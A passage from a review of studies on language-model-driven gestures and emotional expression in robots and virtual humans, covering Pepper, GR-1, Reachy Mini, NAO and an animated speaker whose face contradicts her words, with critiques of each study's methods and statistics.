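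Most of those pairs, 1,350 of them, compared gestures within a category. That equals every ordered pair of the ten gestures in each of five categories, counted once for each of the three ratings. Another 150 compared gestures from different rounds. So in nine out of ten comparisons, the two gestures had originally accompanied different phrases. A nod made for one encouraging remark could be rated above a wave made for another. This teaches the model which gestures do well for encouragement in general, but probably teaches it less about which gesture fits a particular sentence.

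A language model condensed all the comments on a gesture into one description, which software added to the conversation history in the prompt, along with the phrase and the gesture's code. This doesn't change the parameters of the model that writes the gestures, but the next time it writes one for that phrase, its prompt includes its earlier attempts and what people disliked about them. By the fifth round, the model had trained on 4,000 evaluations and its prompt held four rounds of feedback.

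### What changed over five rounds

All three ratings were higher in round five than in round one, in all five categories. Relevance and fluidity improved most. The relevance of the encouragement gestures, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness barely improved, and its largest gain was 0.32 points, for apologies. Even after all the training, only about half of the evaluations in the final round were above 3, a middling mark.

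Lee and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every measure in every category, which is surprising for gains in expressiveness of 0.32 or less. If each test compared ten phrase averages with ten others, a gap that small would reach p < 0.001 only if the averages within each set varied less than one would expect with just 20 raters per phrase. The gains in relevance are easier to believe, but each round had different raters, so more generous raters in later rounds could also make the scores look better.

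The improvement wasn't steady, either. The ratings rose most in round two, then partly fell back before recovering. To find out which kind of feedback was responsible, the team tested the trained model without the comments in its prompt, and the original model with them. The comments produced the largest gains overall, while the training mostly helped relevance and fluidity. This helps anyone with a small budget, because adding text to a prompt costs far less than retraining a model.

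In round one, Pepper mostly raised its arms and opened its hands, whatever it was saying. People complained about the arms, and in round two the model almost stopped moving them. In round three, it often replaced full-body gestures with a nod. In round four, the arms moved more slowly and Pepper began bending its torso forward when it apologized, though its head still moved abruptly. By round five, the model was reusing sequences from earlier rounds. When the team removed the conversation history, the trained model used the same four or five gestures for everything.

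So part of the improvement came from the robot moving less. Viewers were more tolerant of a robot that did too little than of one that moved jerkily or made an irrelevant gesture, and a nod is hard to get badly wrong. That would explain why relevance and fluidity rose more than expressiveness. This is disappointing for a method whose main attraction is that it can produce any gesture.

### What the test leaves out

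Every round used the same 50 phrases, so from round two onwards the model was writing gestures for phrases it had already trained on, with people's comments on those phrases in its prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test it on new phrases. This is a serious gap, because the reason to generate gestures is to handle replies that nobody planned.

None of the phrases involved grief or bad news. The closest were apologies for small things, such as "Sorry if that caused any confusion". A bow that suits this apology could look theatrical to someone who has just said that her husband died, and the instruction to "stay positive" would probably not help. The raters judged whether a gesture matched Pepper's words, not whether it suited the listener, and nobody in the study was upset.

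People watched Pepper on video and didn't talk to it. A video hides the wait while the model writes its commands, and it can't show how people feel when a moving arm is within reach. It also can't show how gestures affect trust after Pepper makes a mistake, which a separate experiment on the same robot examined.

The study also doesn't compare the generated gestures with Pepper's built-in animations. Maxtronics' *ALSpeakingMovement*, part of the documentation for the robot's software, describes a feature that plays short, neutral animations at random while Pepper talks, or specific ones when it detects a keyword. For example, Pepper can point at itself when it says "I". This feature is crude, but it needs no language model. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether five rounds of feedback made the generated gestures any better than the built-in ones.

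### Hand positions and motion settings

A language model can describe where a robot's hands should go instead of giving joint angles. In *EMOTION*, a project at Apple, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o do this for GR-1, a humanoid robot from the company Fourier. A gesture consists of ten moments, each with 22 numbers. For each hand, three give its position, three its orientation, and five how far each finger is open. Separate software then works out the joint angles that would put the hands there. The team had also tried having GPT-4o write joint angles, but it had difficulty interpreting the examples and writing new sequences in that form. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' gestures started out so stiff.

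GPT-4o got only two examples to imitate, an idle pose and a wave, both recorded from a person wearing a headset. It used these to produce ten gestures, including a thumbs-up, air quotes and a "stop" sign. In a second version, EMOTION++, a researcher watched each gesture in simulation and asked for changes in plain language, such as "make both hands lower". Each gesture took 1.9 rounds of feedback on average.

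Twenty-two people at the company watched videos of both versions and of the same gestures recorded for the robot by a human operator. They rated the videos for naturalness and understandability on seven-point scales.

- Without feedback, the generated gestures did not differ detectably from the operator's (p = 0.267 for naturalness and p = 0.528 for understandability).
- With feedback, they beat the first version on both measures (p = 0.0014 and p = 0.019) and were easier to understand than the operator's (p = 0.003).

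These results make the method look slightly better than it is. The operator was working through GR-1's clumsy fingers, so the benchmark was well below a real human gesture. Before rating, participants saw a video of a person making the gesture and read what it meant. Even so, some thought the "listening" gesture could be mistaken for surrender. The analysis also treated the ratings as independent although each person had rated all three versions, much the same mistake as in the Furhat study. With only 22 raters, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

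The larger obstacle to using EMOTION in conversation is speed. A gesture took 26.8 seconds to generate, and each round of feedback took another 21.2 seconds. In the most common failure, the software could not find a collision-free path for a sequence, and someone then had to regenerate or correct it.

*GPT-Driven Gestures* (Roy, Croft and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a much smaller task, using a Unitree Go1, a robot with four legs and no arms. The researchers defined a set of adjustable motion parameters, and a GPT model selected parameters and values to express a given internal state. In a two-part study with 120 people, participants identified the intended state significantly more often than when the settings were random, and about as often as when humans had chosen them. Testing whether people can recognise what a robot is expressing is more informative than asking whether its movements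 look expressive. Some states still looked alike, and the team found that it could identify likely confusions by measuring how far apart two sets of motion settings were.

### Generated movement or a fixed library

Lee and colleagues' model ended up with a small repertoire of movements, although generated movement could in principle vary endlessly. Lim and colleagues had 430 recorded gestures to choose from on the same robot. It isn't clear that a robot needs endless variety, since Sophia's ratings levelled off at 37 poses.

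The library has a clearer advantage in safety. An engineer can test every recorded gesture on the real robot and remove the ones that cause trouble, whereas a generated sequence may run for the first time in front of a person.

Pepper has some protection against hitting itself. According to *Self-collision avoidance*, another part of its software documentation, the robot represents its body as a set of spheres and capsules and measures the distance *D* between an arm and whatever the arm might hit. At each step, it finds the joint speeds *v* closest to the commanded ones by minimising ½‖*v* − *v*_command‖², while keeping the arm from travelling *D* or more towards the body before the next step. The gesture that people see may therefore differ from the one the language model wrote.

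A second system slows Pepper's arms when a person or object is close, almost to a standstill if the arm is very near. *External-collision avoidance* explains that it also slows them in areas the sensors can't see, and that these areas become "unknown" within five seconds if the robot stands still. Pepper usually stands still while it talks, so a wide gesture may run slowly and finish after the sentence. The system works only while the robot's navigation software is running. Maxtronics' *External-collision avoidance API* states that a program can switch off the protection for the arms without the owner's consent, which is a good reason to restrict a language model to approved functions instead of letting it write arbitrary code.

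Predictability depends partly on temperature. At 1.5, Pepper may respond to the same sentence with a different movement the next time, so nobody can approve its gestures in advance. When the model chooses from a library, the movements are known, but it can still choose the wrong one. In *EmoPose*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their system for the G1 humanoid has 29 named arm movements in eight classes, such as agreeing, welcoming and comforting. GPT-5.5 picks a movement, an intensity from 1 to 5 and the phrase it should go with, but does not set joint angles. Software scales the movement to match the intensity and keeps every joint within its limits.

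The gesture's timing follows the position of the chosen phrase in the reply, which is simple and better than guessing delays. If the middle of the phrase comes halfway through the text, the gesture starts halfway through the audio.

On 480 test sentences, GPT-5.5 chose the right class 76.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% when the wording was obvious and 61% when the meaning was only implied. On the harder sentences, it mistook about 40% of welcomes for occasions to comfort someone, so an arriving visitor could get a consoling gesture that had been tested on the robot but didn't fit the situation. All 29 movements ran on the physical G1, but Peng and colleagues did not ask viewers what they thought of them. The model took about 3.5 seconds to respond, while the software constructed the movement in less than a millisecond on average.

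A motion generator trained on recordings of people can also produce new gestures within set limits. *GestAdapt* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on six collections of speech and movement. The generator takes the robot's speech and a box in which the wrists should stay, so a robot beside a wall makes a smaller gesture from the start. Viewers rated its gestures 3.24 out of 5 when the box changed, compared with 2.43 for a version trained without the box and 3.68 for the reference motions. On a real Reachy2 humanoid, people ranked its gestures first in 69.7% of comparisons, where the alternatives included human movements that software had forced into the box afterwards. This counts against letting a model write any movement and relying on the robot's safety software to fix it.

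A library of tested gestures is currently the better choice for a robot that talks to people who may be upset. Generated movement is more useful before the conversation starts, when a designer can wait 27 seconds for a new gesture, watch it in simulation, ask for the hands to be lower and add it to the library once it works. Huang and colleagues got their best results in a similar way.

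## Reachy Mini: a live voice model calls up recorded emotions

Reachy Mini is a small desktop robot from Pollen Robotics and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Prices start at $399, according to Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini blog*. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini documentation* lists nine motors, of which six move the head, one turns the body and two move a pair of antennas. None of them moves the face, so the robot has to show emotion with its head, body, antennas and speaker.

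In the robot's open-source conversation app, the language model calls a function such as play_emotion with the name of a recording, and the app plays that recording on the robot. With Pepper, the model wrote the joint angles itself. The app is in regular use. Marafioti, Mahla and Frere (2026), in *Reachy Mini talks with an open realtime voice*, count 9,000 robots and 15,000 hours of conversation a month, or about 100 minutes per robot.

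### Which model supplies the voice

The developers changed the model several times in 2026. In January, the first robots used OpenAI's GPT-realtime, which cost $15,000 in one month for 2,000 robots, according to Hugging Face's engineering notes. Schaeff's *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini* describes a spring version that used Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview by default. By June, the app's documentation, *Reachy Mini Conversation App*, listed Hugging Face's server as the default, with the Google model and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 as options. Since July, the app has supported only that server's engine, Hugging Voice.

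Hugging Voice is not a live voice model. It is a chain in which one model, Parakeet, transcribes the user, a second, Gemma 4 31B, writes the reply, and a third, Qwen3-TTS, speaks it. Running it costs 25 cents an hour, compared with about $3 for GPT-realtime. It uses the same protocol as OpenAI's service, so the app receives speech and function calls in the same form from either. (Hugging Face points out that the protocol doesn't reveal whether OpenAI's own service is a single model or a chain.)

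The current Reachy Mini software has therefore returned to the arrangement that loses the speaker's tone. This section still covers the live version in detail because it shows what happens when one model controls both the voice and the choice of movement.

### One turn from microphone to motor

In Schaeff's version, a turn works like this:

1. When the app starts, it sends Gemini the system prompt, the name of a voice, and a description of every function the model may call.
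2. The app streams the microphone's audio to Gemini at 16,000 samples a second. If there is a camera, it also sends one picture a second, so the model might see tears as well as hear a shaking voice.
3. Gemini streams speech back at 24,000 samples a second. Transcripts of both speakers and any function calls arrive over the same connection.
4. The app plays the speech and passes a copy to the code that makes the head sway. It hands each function call to a background task, so the voice doesn't have to stop while the app deals with a movement.
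5. The task adds the movement to a queue and reports back to the model, which can then mention what the robot did.
6. A loop that runs 60 times a second works out where the head, body and antennas should be and sends the positions to the motors.

In Schaeff's outline, the model receives a report after the move is queued, and the outline doesn't indicate that the move has finished by then. If the code works this way, the robot could announce "I just did a little happy dance" while the dance is still in the queue.

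Besides play_emotion, the model can call dance, move_head, camera and head_tracking, which turns face tracking on or off. It can also call do_nothing to stay still when the app prompts it to choose an action. The June version renamed this function idle_do_nothing and limited it to times when nobody is talking.

The emotions come from an open collection, Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini Emotions Library*. Each recording is a file of head, antenna and body positions over time, paired with its own sound file. *Emotions Wheel*, an app for browsing the collection, lists 138 movements in eight families. The collection offers far more variety than Furhat's six labels, but the length and rhythm of each recording don't depend on what the robot is saying.

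### Queued movements and added movements

The loop combines two kinds of movement. The main movements are dances, emotions and deliberate changes of head position, which the robot performs one at a time in the order they were queued. Speech sway and face tracking are small adjustments that the loop adds to the current main movement. If an emotion clip lowers the head by 20 degrees and the sway adds 3, the head goes down 23. When idle, the robot rises and falls gently as if breathing.

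This is a sensible way to keep a robot moving without making the model direct every motor. The sway responds directly to the audio, so it should stay closely in time with the voice. An emotion clip starts only after the model has called it and the queue has reached it, which could be well before or after the relevant words. The sway also continues during every clip, whatever the emotion, so lively speech can make the robot bob energetically in a sad pose.

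### The files that set the persona

Each persona is a folder of plain-text files. The file instructions.txt holds the system prompt, tools.txt lists the functions the model may call, and an optional voice.txt sets the voice. A developer can stop the robot from dancing by putting a # in front of "dance" in tools.txt, which requires no programming.

Schaeff counts 15 ready-made personas, including a bored teenager, a "hype bot" with maximum enthusiasm, and one that apologises for everything. In the June version, a user could switch persona mid-conversation, but this changed only the instructions. The app loaded its list of functions at startup and kept it until a restart. Someone who started the app with the hype bot and switched to a gentle listener would have had the listener's instructions with the hype bot's functions. Any persona created in the app's web page also began with a copy of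 the default function list.

By November, the official page for Pollen Robotics' *Conversation App* advertised a choice of functions for each persona. For a grieving user, that choice matters more than the wording of the prompt, because a model can ignore an instruction not to dance but can't call a dance function the app hasn't given it.

### How far a prompt can steer the tone

With a live voice model, no separate program controls how a sentence sounds. Developers can influence the sound by choosing a voice, from eight in Schaeff's version, or by describing the delivery they want in the system prompt. OpenAI's guide to realtime conversations includes the sample instruction "Speak clearly and briefly", which covers both delivery and length. A developer could also ask for a slow, quiet voice whenever someone mentions a loss.

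The model may not follow such an instruction, and no step checks whether it did. The session settings Schaeff shows include a voice and a prompt but no control for sadness, pitch or intensity. The instruction also has to cover the whole conversation unless the app replaces it. The protocol allows new instructions partway through, so an app could switch to gentler ones after someone mentions a death, if it detects the mention.

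The prompt has even less control over tone in Hugging Voice. The speech synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, receives clean text and a few settings, so an instruction to sound gentle can affect the voice only through the words Gemma writes. The synthesiser may well read "I'm so sorry" softly anyway. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini goes fully local* (2026) describes it as "expressive" but doesn't measure how well its intonation suits a sentence.

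In both versions, the model chooses the movement separately from the words. Having one model choose both is an advantage over the Microsoft robot's separate gesture engine, but Schaeff describes nothing that compares the clip with the sound of the voice. The clip may also have its own sound. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a program can play a movement with its sound off, which would be safer when the robot is offering condolences.

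### A constructed example: news of a death

The conversation below is invented, based on the published design. The robot has a cheerful persona with dancing enabled. The lengths of its movements are also made up, but its reply delay of about 1.1 seconds is typical of Hugging Voice.

| Time | User | Robot's voice | Robot's body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Finishes saying "Go on, cheer me up." | Silent | Breathing movement |
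| 1 s | Listens | "Here's my best move!" | A 12-second dance starts, and a happy clip waits behind it |
| 5 to 7 s | "I can't laugh today. My brother died on Sunday." | Silent | Still dancing |
| 8 s | Listens | "I'm so sorry. What was he like?" | Still dancing, now with speech sway, while a sad clip joins the queue |
| 13 s | Silent | Silent | The dance ends and the happy clip starts |
| 16 s | Silent | Silent | The sad clip finally starts |
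| 20 s | Silent | Silent | Breathing movement |
| 35 s | Silent | Silent | The app prompts the model to do something, and it may choose another dance |

The words are right throughout, but the movements cause trouble, starting with a dance that the user requested before she mentioned her brother. Schaeff's version clears the queued audio when a user interrupts, but the walkthrough doesn't mention clearing the queued movements. Hugging Voice handles interruptions more thoroughly by numbering each reply and, after an interruption, discarding any speech or text with an old number. However, functions run in the robot's app, not on the voice server, so discarding the old reply can't by itself remove a dance the app has already queued.

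The model could fix this by calling stop_dance and stop_emotion, which clear queued movements, but it might not call them while composing a condolence. The app could more reliably cancel playful movements whenever the user starts to speak. The robot's software already has a command that stops a movement partway through.

The sad clip is late because it waits for the dance and the happy clip to finish. By the time the robot lowers its head, it has been silent for several seconds, and the user could take the movement as a reaction to her silence. A clip can be late even when the queue is empty. Hugging Voice's median delay before speech is 1.13 seconds, but its slowest turns reach 2.95 seconds, which Hugging Face attributes to long conversations and function calls. A turn that requires the robot to show an emotion is therefore more likely to be slow, as sometimes happened with Furhat.

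The last fault is in a timer that sends the model a message when nobody has spoken and the robot has been idle for more than 15 seconds. In Schaeff's version, the message tells the model that it has been idle for a while, adds "Feel free to get creative" and suggests dancing, showing an emotion, looking around, doing nothing or "just be yourself". This keeps a robot entertaining at a trade-fair stand, but someone who has just talked about a death may easily stay silent for 15 seconds, and the model would then receive the same suggestions.

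The model still has the conversation in its context, so a capable one would probably often choose do_nothing. But the message doesn't mention the conversation, and it lists dancing first. A better version could ask the model to consider the user's last remark, or the app could switch the timer off after a serious one.

In *Reachy Mini Not Speaking*, the software on Chavda's robot had failed to find the microphone and speaker. The robot still danced, played emotions and called do_nothing by itself, once giving "contemplating existence" as the reason. The fault was harmless and upset nobody, but it confirms that the idle movements can continue when no speech reaches the model.

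Hugging Voice may also miss or interrupt a quiet or halting speaker. It registers speech only after 384 milliseconds of sound, and Hugging Face describes it as "deaf" to very short answers such as "Ok". It might therefore miss a mourner's murmured "yeah". It treats a turn as finished after about a second without speech, so the robot may start answering when someone pauses mid-sentence to steady their voice. Hugging Face chose this length as a compromise, since a longer wait would slow every reply and a shorter one would interrupt people more.

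A similar clash between a cheerful persona and a sad user has occurred in a real product, the talking toy Gabbo. Other Reachy Mini apps could have the same timing faults, because Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps* offers developers a template that includes the audio, function-call and movement code.

### Taking movement from the robot's words

One remedy is to stop relying on the model to call a suitable clip. Brain Wave Collective's *Reachy Mini Anima Conversation App*, a fork (modified copy) of the conversation app, adds emotional movements that are "based entirely on the words being spoken by the robot". The robot in the example would presumably lower its head because it was saying "I'm so sorry", whether or not the model had called play_emotion.

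This should help with a missing or badly chosen clip. But if the model responds cheerfully to a bereavement, Anima may make the body look cheerful too. The text also wouldn't show whether the voice model had spoken a sentence warmly or flatly.

Brain Wave Collective doesn't explain how Anima turns words into movement and reports no tests. The fork still lists dance and play_emotion among its functions and otherwise works like the original. Unless Anima's movements can override the queue, the dance in the example would still be playing during the condolence.

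### Fitting gestures to the length of the speech

Chen and Bian (2026) built and tested a more ambitious remedy, *ReSIn-HR*, for NAO, a small humanoid with 25 controllable joints. The system, described in *Real-Time Synchronized Interaction Framework for Emotion-Aware Humanoid Robots*, plans the words, emotion and gesture together, then stretches or compresses the gesture to fit the speech.

A speech model called SenseVoice transcribes the user's speech and estimates how pleasant and how agitated they sound. The language model Qwen then writes a reply in short segments, each with its own emotion. For each segment, software finds similar gestures in a library and gives them to Qwen as examples, along with NAO's joint limits and the pose in which the previous segment ended. Qwen writes a new gesture as a series of keyframes, which are joint positions at set times. If the gesture exceeds a joint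 limit, the software sends Qwen a description of the error and requests a new version, starting either from the last valid pose or from scratch.

The timing rule is simple. Let *T̂* be the predicted length of the speech. The gesture lasts

*T* = *β* × *T̂*

where *β* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and reflects the emotional rhythm. Each part of the gesture has a weight *α*, its share of the total time, and the weights add up to 1. Part *i* starts at

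*t*ᵢ = *T* × (*α*₁ + … + *α*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a condolence lasts two seconds, *β* is 1, and the robot lowers its head, holds the pose and comes back up, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The three parts start at 0, 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. If the same sentence takes three seconds, they start at 0, 0.6 and 2.1 seconds, so the head stays down longer and still comes up as the sentence ends, whereas a fixed two-second recording would finish a second early.

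Chen and Bian are not entirely clear about the source of the predicted length. They say at one point that the module analysing the user's speech supplies it, but the user's sentence is a poor guide to the length of the robot's answer. Their worked example uses the length of the robot's own synthesised sentences, which makes more sense. In that example, someone says neutrally that kids are talking by the door, and the robot responds rather cheerfully, "That sounds like a nice scene". The system scores this answer at +7 for pleasantness and raises the pitch of the voice by a quarter.

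If the speech drifts from the plan, the software can simplify the gesture or reschedule its keyframes. NAO can't natively replan a movement while performing it, so some corrections may have to wait for the next segment.

#### The test on NAO

Chen and Bian compared the full system with four reduced versions of it and with a fixed gesture library. They measured the average gap between gesture keyframes and the matching points in the speech. Twenty people also rated the gestures from 1 to 7 for how well they suited the words, how well they conveyed the intended emotion, and how natural they looked.

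| Version | Timing error | Suits the words | Conveys the emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gesture library | 635 ms | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Speech timing only | 168 ms | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Text only | 492 ms | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Full system without time alignment | 388 ms | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Full system without emotion scaling | 225 ms | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Full system | 218 ms | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

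The full system cut the timing error by about two-thirds compared with the fixed library, and people preferred it on all three ratings. Chen and Bian describe its timing as the best of the six, but the version that followed only the speech had a smaller error, 168 milliseconds. People still rated that version lower, which suggests that good timing helps little when a gesture has little to do with the words.

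Better timing seems to have helped surprisingly little. Time alignment reduced the error from 388 to 218 milliseconds, but the ratings rose by only 0.1 for naturalness and 0.2 for emotion. Perhaps viewers don't much mind an error of a third of a second. The faults in the Reachy Mini example last several seconds, so this test can't show how much fixing them would help.

Emotion scaling made even less difference, raising the emotion rating from 4.1 to 4.2 and leaving the other two ratings unchanged. This comparison may understate the value of emotion, because the version without scaling could still pick emotional gestures from the library. But it gives little evidence that adjusting a gesture's size and speed to the emotion matters much to viewers.

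Some of the reported statistics don't fit the table. Chen and Bian report a 21% improvement in conveying emotion, but a rise from 3.4 to 4.2 is about 24%, and percentages are a poor way to describe changes on a scale that starts at 1. They also state that the full system significantly beat every other version, but to one decimal place, two of its ratings equal those of the version without emotion scaling. The full system's score for conveying emotion is a clearer result, at 4.2 out of 7, just above the middle of the scale.

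Chen and Bian report an average execution delay of 85 milliseconds, which they attribute mainly to adjusting and aligning the gesture. They give no separate figure for the time Qwen needs to write the reply and the keyframes, which could be much longer, as it was when GPT-4o wrote gestures for Huang and colleagues. The raters judged whether a gesture conveyed the intended emotion, not whether that emotion was right for the listener.

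Reachy Mini could use ReSIn-HR's timing rule without a model writing new gestures. Qwen3-TTS generates speech about 4.8 times faster than the robot plays it, so the app would know the length of a two-second condolence after roughly half a second. It could then stretch a recorded clip to that length and start it when the speech starts. The app would first have to clear the dance from the queue, which the timing rule doesn't address.

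## A virtual speaker whose body contradicts her words

People often contradict their own words, for instance by thanking someone with a scowl or by saying they are fine when they plainly aren't. Designers of talking robots usually treat such a clash between words and body as a fault. *LLM-Based Selection of Incongruent Verbal and Nonverbal Behavior for Virtual Humans* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) tests whether a language model can tell when a person would contradict their words this way, and whether viewers understand a virtual human who does so. A later version, *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, has more scenarios and a third experiment.

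The speaker in these experiments is an animated woman on a screen, not a robot. Animation can raise one corner of her mouth or tense her brow for a single word. Most robots can't do that, and Reachy Mini can't move its face at all. Actuators are also slow. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026) allowed an android with air-driven facial actuators half a second to form each expression. At that speed, a worried look that began with the word "yes" would not fully form until the word was over.

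One use the researchers have in mind is training counsellors with virtual patients. If a patient's facial expressions always match her words, trainees can't practise noticing distress that she is trying to hide.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The taxonomy sorts mismatches by what they do in a conversation:

- **Strengthening** is irony, in which the face shows that the speaker means the opposite of the words. A woman has waited all day for a colleague's part of a report, which arrives ten minutes before the deadline. She says, "Got it, thanks. Just in time," with a crooked smile and lowered brows.
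- **Mitigating** softens a message to spare the listener or keep the peace. A mother has seen her teenage son's report card and says, "We need to work on these grades," but her face is warm.
- **Leaking** lets out a feeling that the speaker wants to hide. Someone's best friend is about to move across the country for a dream job. The words are "I'm really happy for you," but the eyes drop.

Each kind of mismatch can also pair negative words with positive body language. In one of the leaking scenarios, two colleagues who are secretly attracted to each other shelter from the rain under a tiny awning, and one calls it "a terrible situation" while looking pleased.

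### Four ways to ask the model

The later version has 18 scenarios, all written to make a mismatch likely. The researchers gave them, with four different amounts of information, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken.

| What the model received | Scenarios in which it chose a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The speaker's sentence alone | 4 of 18 |
| The sentence and the dialogue before it | 12 of 18 |
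| The sentence, the dialogue and a description of the situation and relationship | 16 of 18 |
| A direct instruction naming the kind of mismatch | 18 of 18 |

In the first version of the test, which had eight scenarios and no direct instruction, every prompt included a note that behaviour might match the words or contradict them. Even so, when the model was given only a sentence, it usually illustrated that sentence, because nothing in it gave a reason for a mismatch.

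The line "This was a complete disaster" shows the problem. When the researchers tried it on the model without any context, the model took the words at face value and chose a face and voice to suit bad news. One of the scenarios has a very similar line. A theatre director and the lead actor are backstage after an opening night that ended in a standing ovation. The actor frets about having rushed a monologue, and the director replies, "It was a complete disaster from start to finish." Now the line is affectionate teasing, which calls for a smile and a playful voice. (The voice stayed on paper, since the animation software couldn't vary it.)

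The model's answers were detailed. In another scenario, a senior manager announces extra weekly reports and asks whether the plan suits the team. A junior employee answers, "Yes, I think this plan would work well for the team." For this line, the model specified:

1. a small, restrained smile, made from action units 6 and 12
2. a brief tension in the brows on "Yes"
3. a small nod, also on "Yes"
4. a glance down or away near the end of the sentence
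5. lips pressed together just after it.

Most people would recognise this employee. But the model described the smile as polite and not fully genuine, while its numbers included action unit 6, the cheek raise that normally marks a genuine smile. Software that followed the numbers would therefore give the employee a sincere smile, which an animator working from the description would avoid. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella report disagreeing with the model about this type of smile, though they otherwise found its choices expressive and fitting.

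The model often used the eyes to contradict the words. In the first version, it specified an average of 1.75 gaze shifts for each positive sentence with negative behaviour, and none when the sentence and behaviour were both positive. It tended to choose an averted gaze for leaking and mitigating, and a direct gaze for irony. This could be useful for robots, since many can turn their head or eyes but can't tighten their lips.

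A warm expression is hard to select for softened criticism because a stern one would also be reasonable. Matching the director's literal words with a smile is obviously wrong, but a mother may well frown at bad grades. To choose warmth, the model has to infer what kind of mother she is and what she wants her son to feel. In the eight-scenario test, the only case where the body language still matched the words when the model had full context was one with negative words.

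A more serious weakness of the counts is that every scenario was meant to produce a mismatch, so a model that contradicted every sentence would have scored 18 out of 18. The test doesn't show whether the model would wrongly contradict sincere sentences, which are most of what a robot will say. The gain from adding a description to the dialogue is also uncertain. Even if the description fixed four scenarios and spoiled none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The increase from 4 to 12 when the model was first given the dialogue is better evidence that context matters.

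### Which speaker seems more positive?

For the first two viewer studies, the researchers animated two scenarios, the late report and the bad grades. Each had two versions with identical words and voice. In the matching version, the figure used the behaviour the model chose when given only the sentence. In the mismatching version, she used the behaviour it chose when also given the dialogue and context. When thanking her colleague, for example, she raised her cheeks, smiled and tossed her head in the matching version, but smiled on one side and lowered her brows in the mismatching version.

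The researchers adjusted the strength and timing of the movements by hand rather than letting the model's instructions drive the animation directly. They also added slight brow raises because the figure's resting face made some expressions look unnatural. The studies therefore test the model's choices after a person has edited them.

In the first study, 49 people saw the two versions of each scenario side by side and picked the speaker with the more positive attitude. Of these, 43 picked the version with positive behaviour when the words were positive, and 46 did when the words were negative. The result is clear, but the test was easy. Both versions had the same words and voice, so viewers could judge only by the face, head and gaze, and they had to pick one version.

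### How much the face changed

A second group of 39 people watched all four videos one at a time. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated how strongly the speaker conveyed seven positive and seven negative emotions, and how positive her words and her behaviour were.

| Words and behaviour | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Words seem positive | Behaviour seems positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, positive behaviour | 2.81 | 1.58 | 4.21 | 4.05 |
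| Positive words, negative behaviour | 2.40 | 1.94 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Negative words, negative behaviour | 1.57 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Negative words, positive behaviour | 1.98 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 3.28 |

The behaviour moved the emotion ratings in the intended direction in both scenarios, by a modest but statistically significant 0.4 to 0.5 points or so. Changing the words without changing whether the behaviour was positive or negative moved the ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points. This suggests that the words had more influence, although the comparison is rough because the two sentences came from different scenarios. Viewers saw more positive than negative emotion in the sarcastic colleague, and more negative than positive emotion in the warm mother.

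The sarcastic colleague's behaviour was meant to be negative, but it scored 2.97, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Some viewers understood the sarcasm. One wrote that her words "contradict her facial expression which expresses contempt and sarcasm". Another gathered that someone had met a deadline, "though she looks angry", noticing the clash but not the irony.

A warm face also made the criticism sound kinder. Viewers rated the same sentence about grades 3.05 for positivity when the mother looked warm and 2.36 when she looked stern (p = 0.002). Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella report the same effect for the positive sentence, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

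### Can viewers tell the three kinds apart?

A speaker can seem less positive for many reasons, so the third study examined what purpose viewers saw in the mismatch. Fifty-seven people watched matching and mismatching videos for each of the three kinds. After each video, they rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the speaker was being sarcastic or teasing, that she was deliberately indirect about her feelings to manage the listener's reaction, and that she was unintentionally revealing a feeling.

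Each of the three kinds of mismatch scored higher on its own statement than the matching videos did. The average rose from 1.98 to 2.99 for strengthening, but only from 2.25 to 2.63 for mitigating. These averages are low, since 3 is the middle of the scale. On average, viewers neither agreed nor disagreed that the sarcastic speaker was sarcastic, and they leaned towards disagreeing that the mitigating speaker was being indirect.

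Leaking was the easiest kind to distinguish. The leaking videos scored higher on the leaking statement than the sarcastic or mitigating ones. On the sarcasm statement, the sarcastic videos scored higher than the mitigating ones but did not differ detectably from the leaking ones. Furhat's misplaced smiles had caused similar confusion.

The mitigating videos did not stand out from the others on the mitigating statement. The researchers attribute this to subtlety, which is plausible because softening works best when the listener doesn't notice it as a technique. The statement may also have described the videos poorly. A mother who names the problem while looking warmly at her son isn't necessarily being indirect. She may be showing that she is both worried about his grades and fond of him.

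The researchers also told viewers nothing about the situation, so that they would judge the behaviour rather than reason from the story. This made the task much harder, because viewers had to interpret the expressions without the dialogue and background that the model had needed to choose them. A person talking to a robot would at least know what they had just said to it.

Participants in the three studies watched short clips of one animated woman but did not talk to her. Each type of mismatch had a single video, the behaviour came from one model, and the clips contained no gestures or changes of posture. All the participants were English speakers recruited online, and the meaning of an averted gaze varies between cultures. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella call their findings exploratory. They consider speed a lesser problem because a smaller model that looks up suitable examples might choose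 behaviour quickly enough for conversation, but they did not test this.

### From the screen to a robot

Ritschel, Aslan and colleagues made a physical robot speak ironically without a large language model in *Irony Man* (2019). They used rules to reverse one emotional word in a chatbot's reply, so that "I hate my worst enemy" became "I love my worst enemy". The software could also add an exaggeration and an interjection such as "Great!". Reeti, a small robot without eyebrows, then spoke the line in a flat or overemphatic voice, with a wink or an averted gaze.

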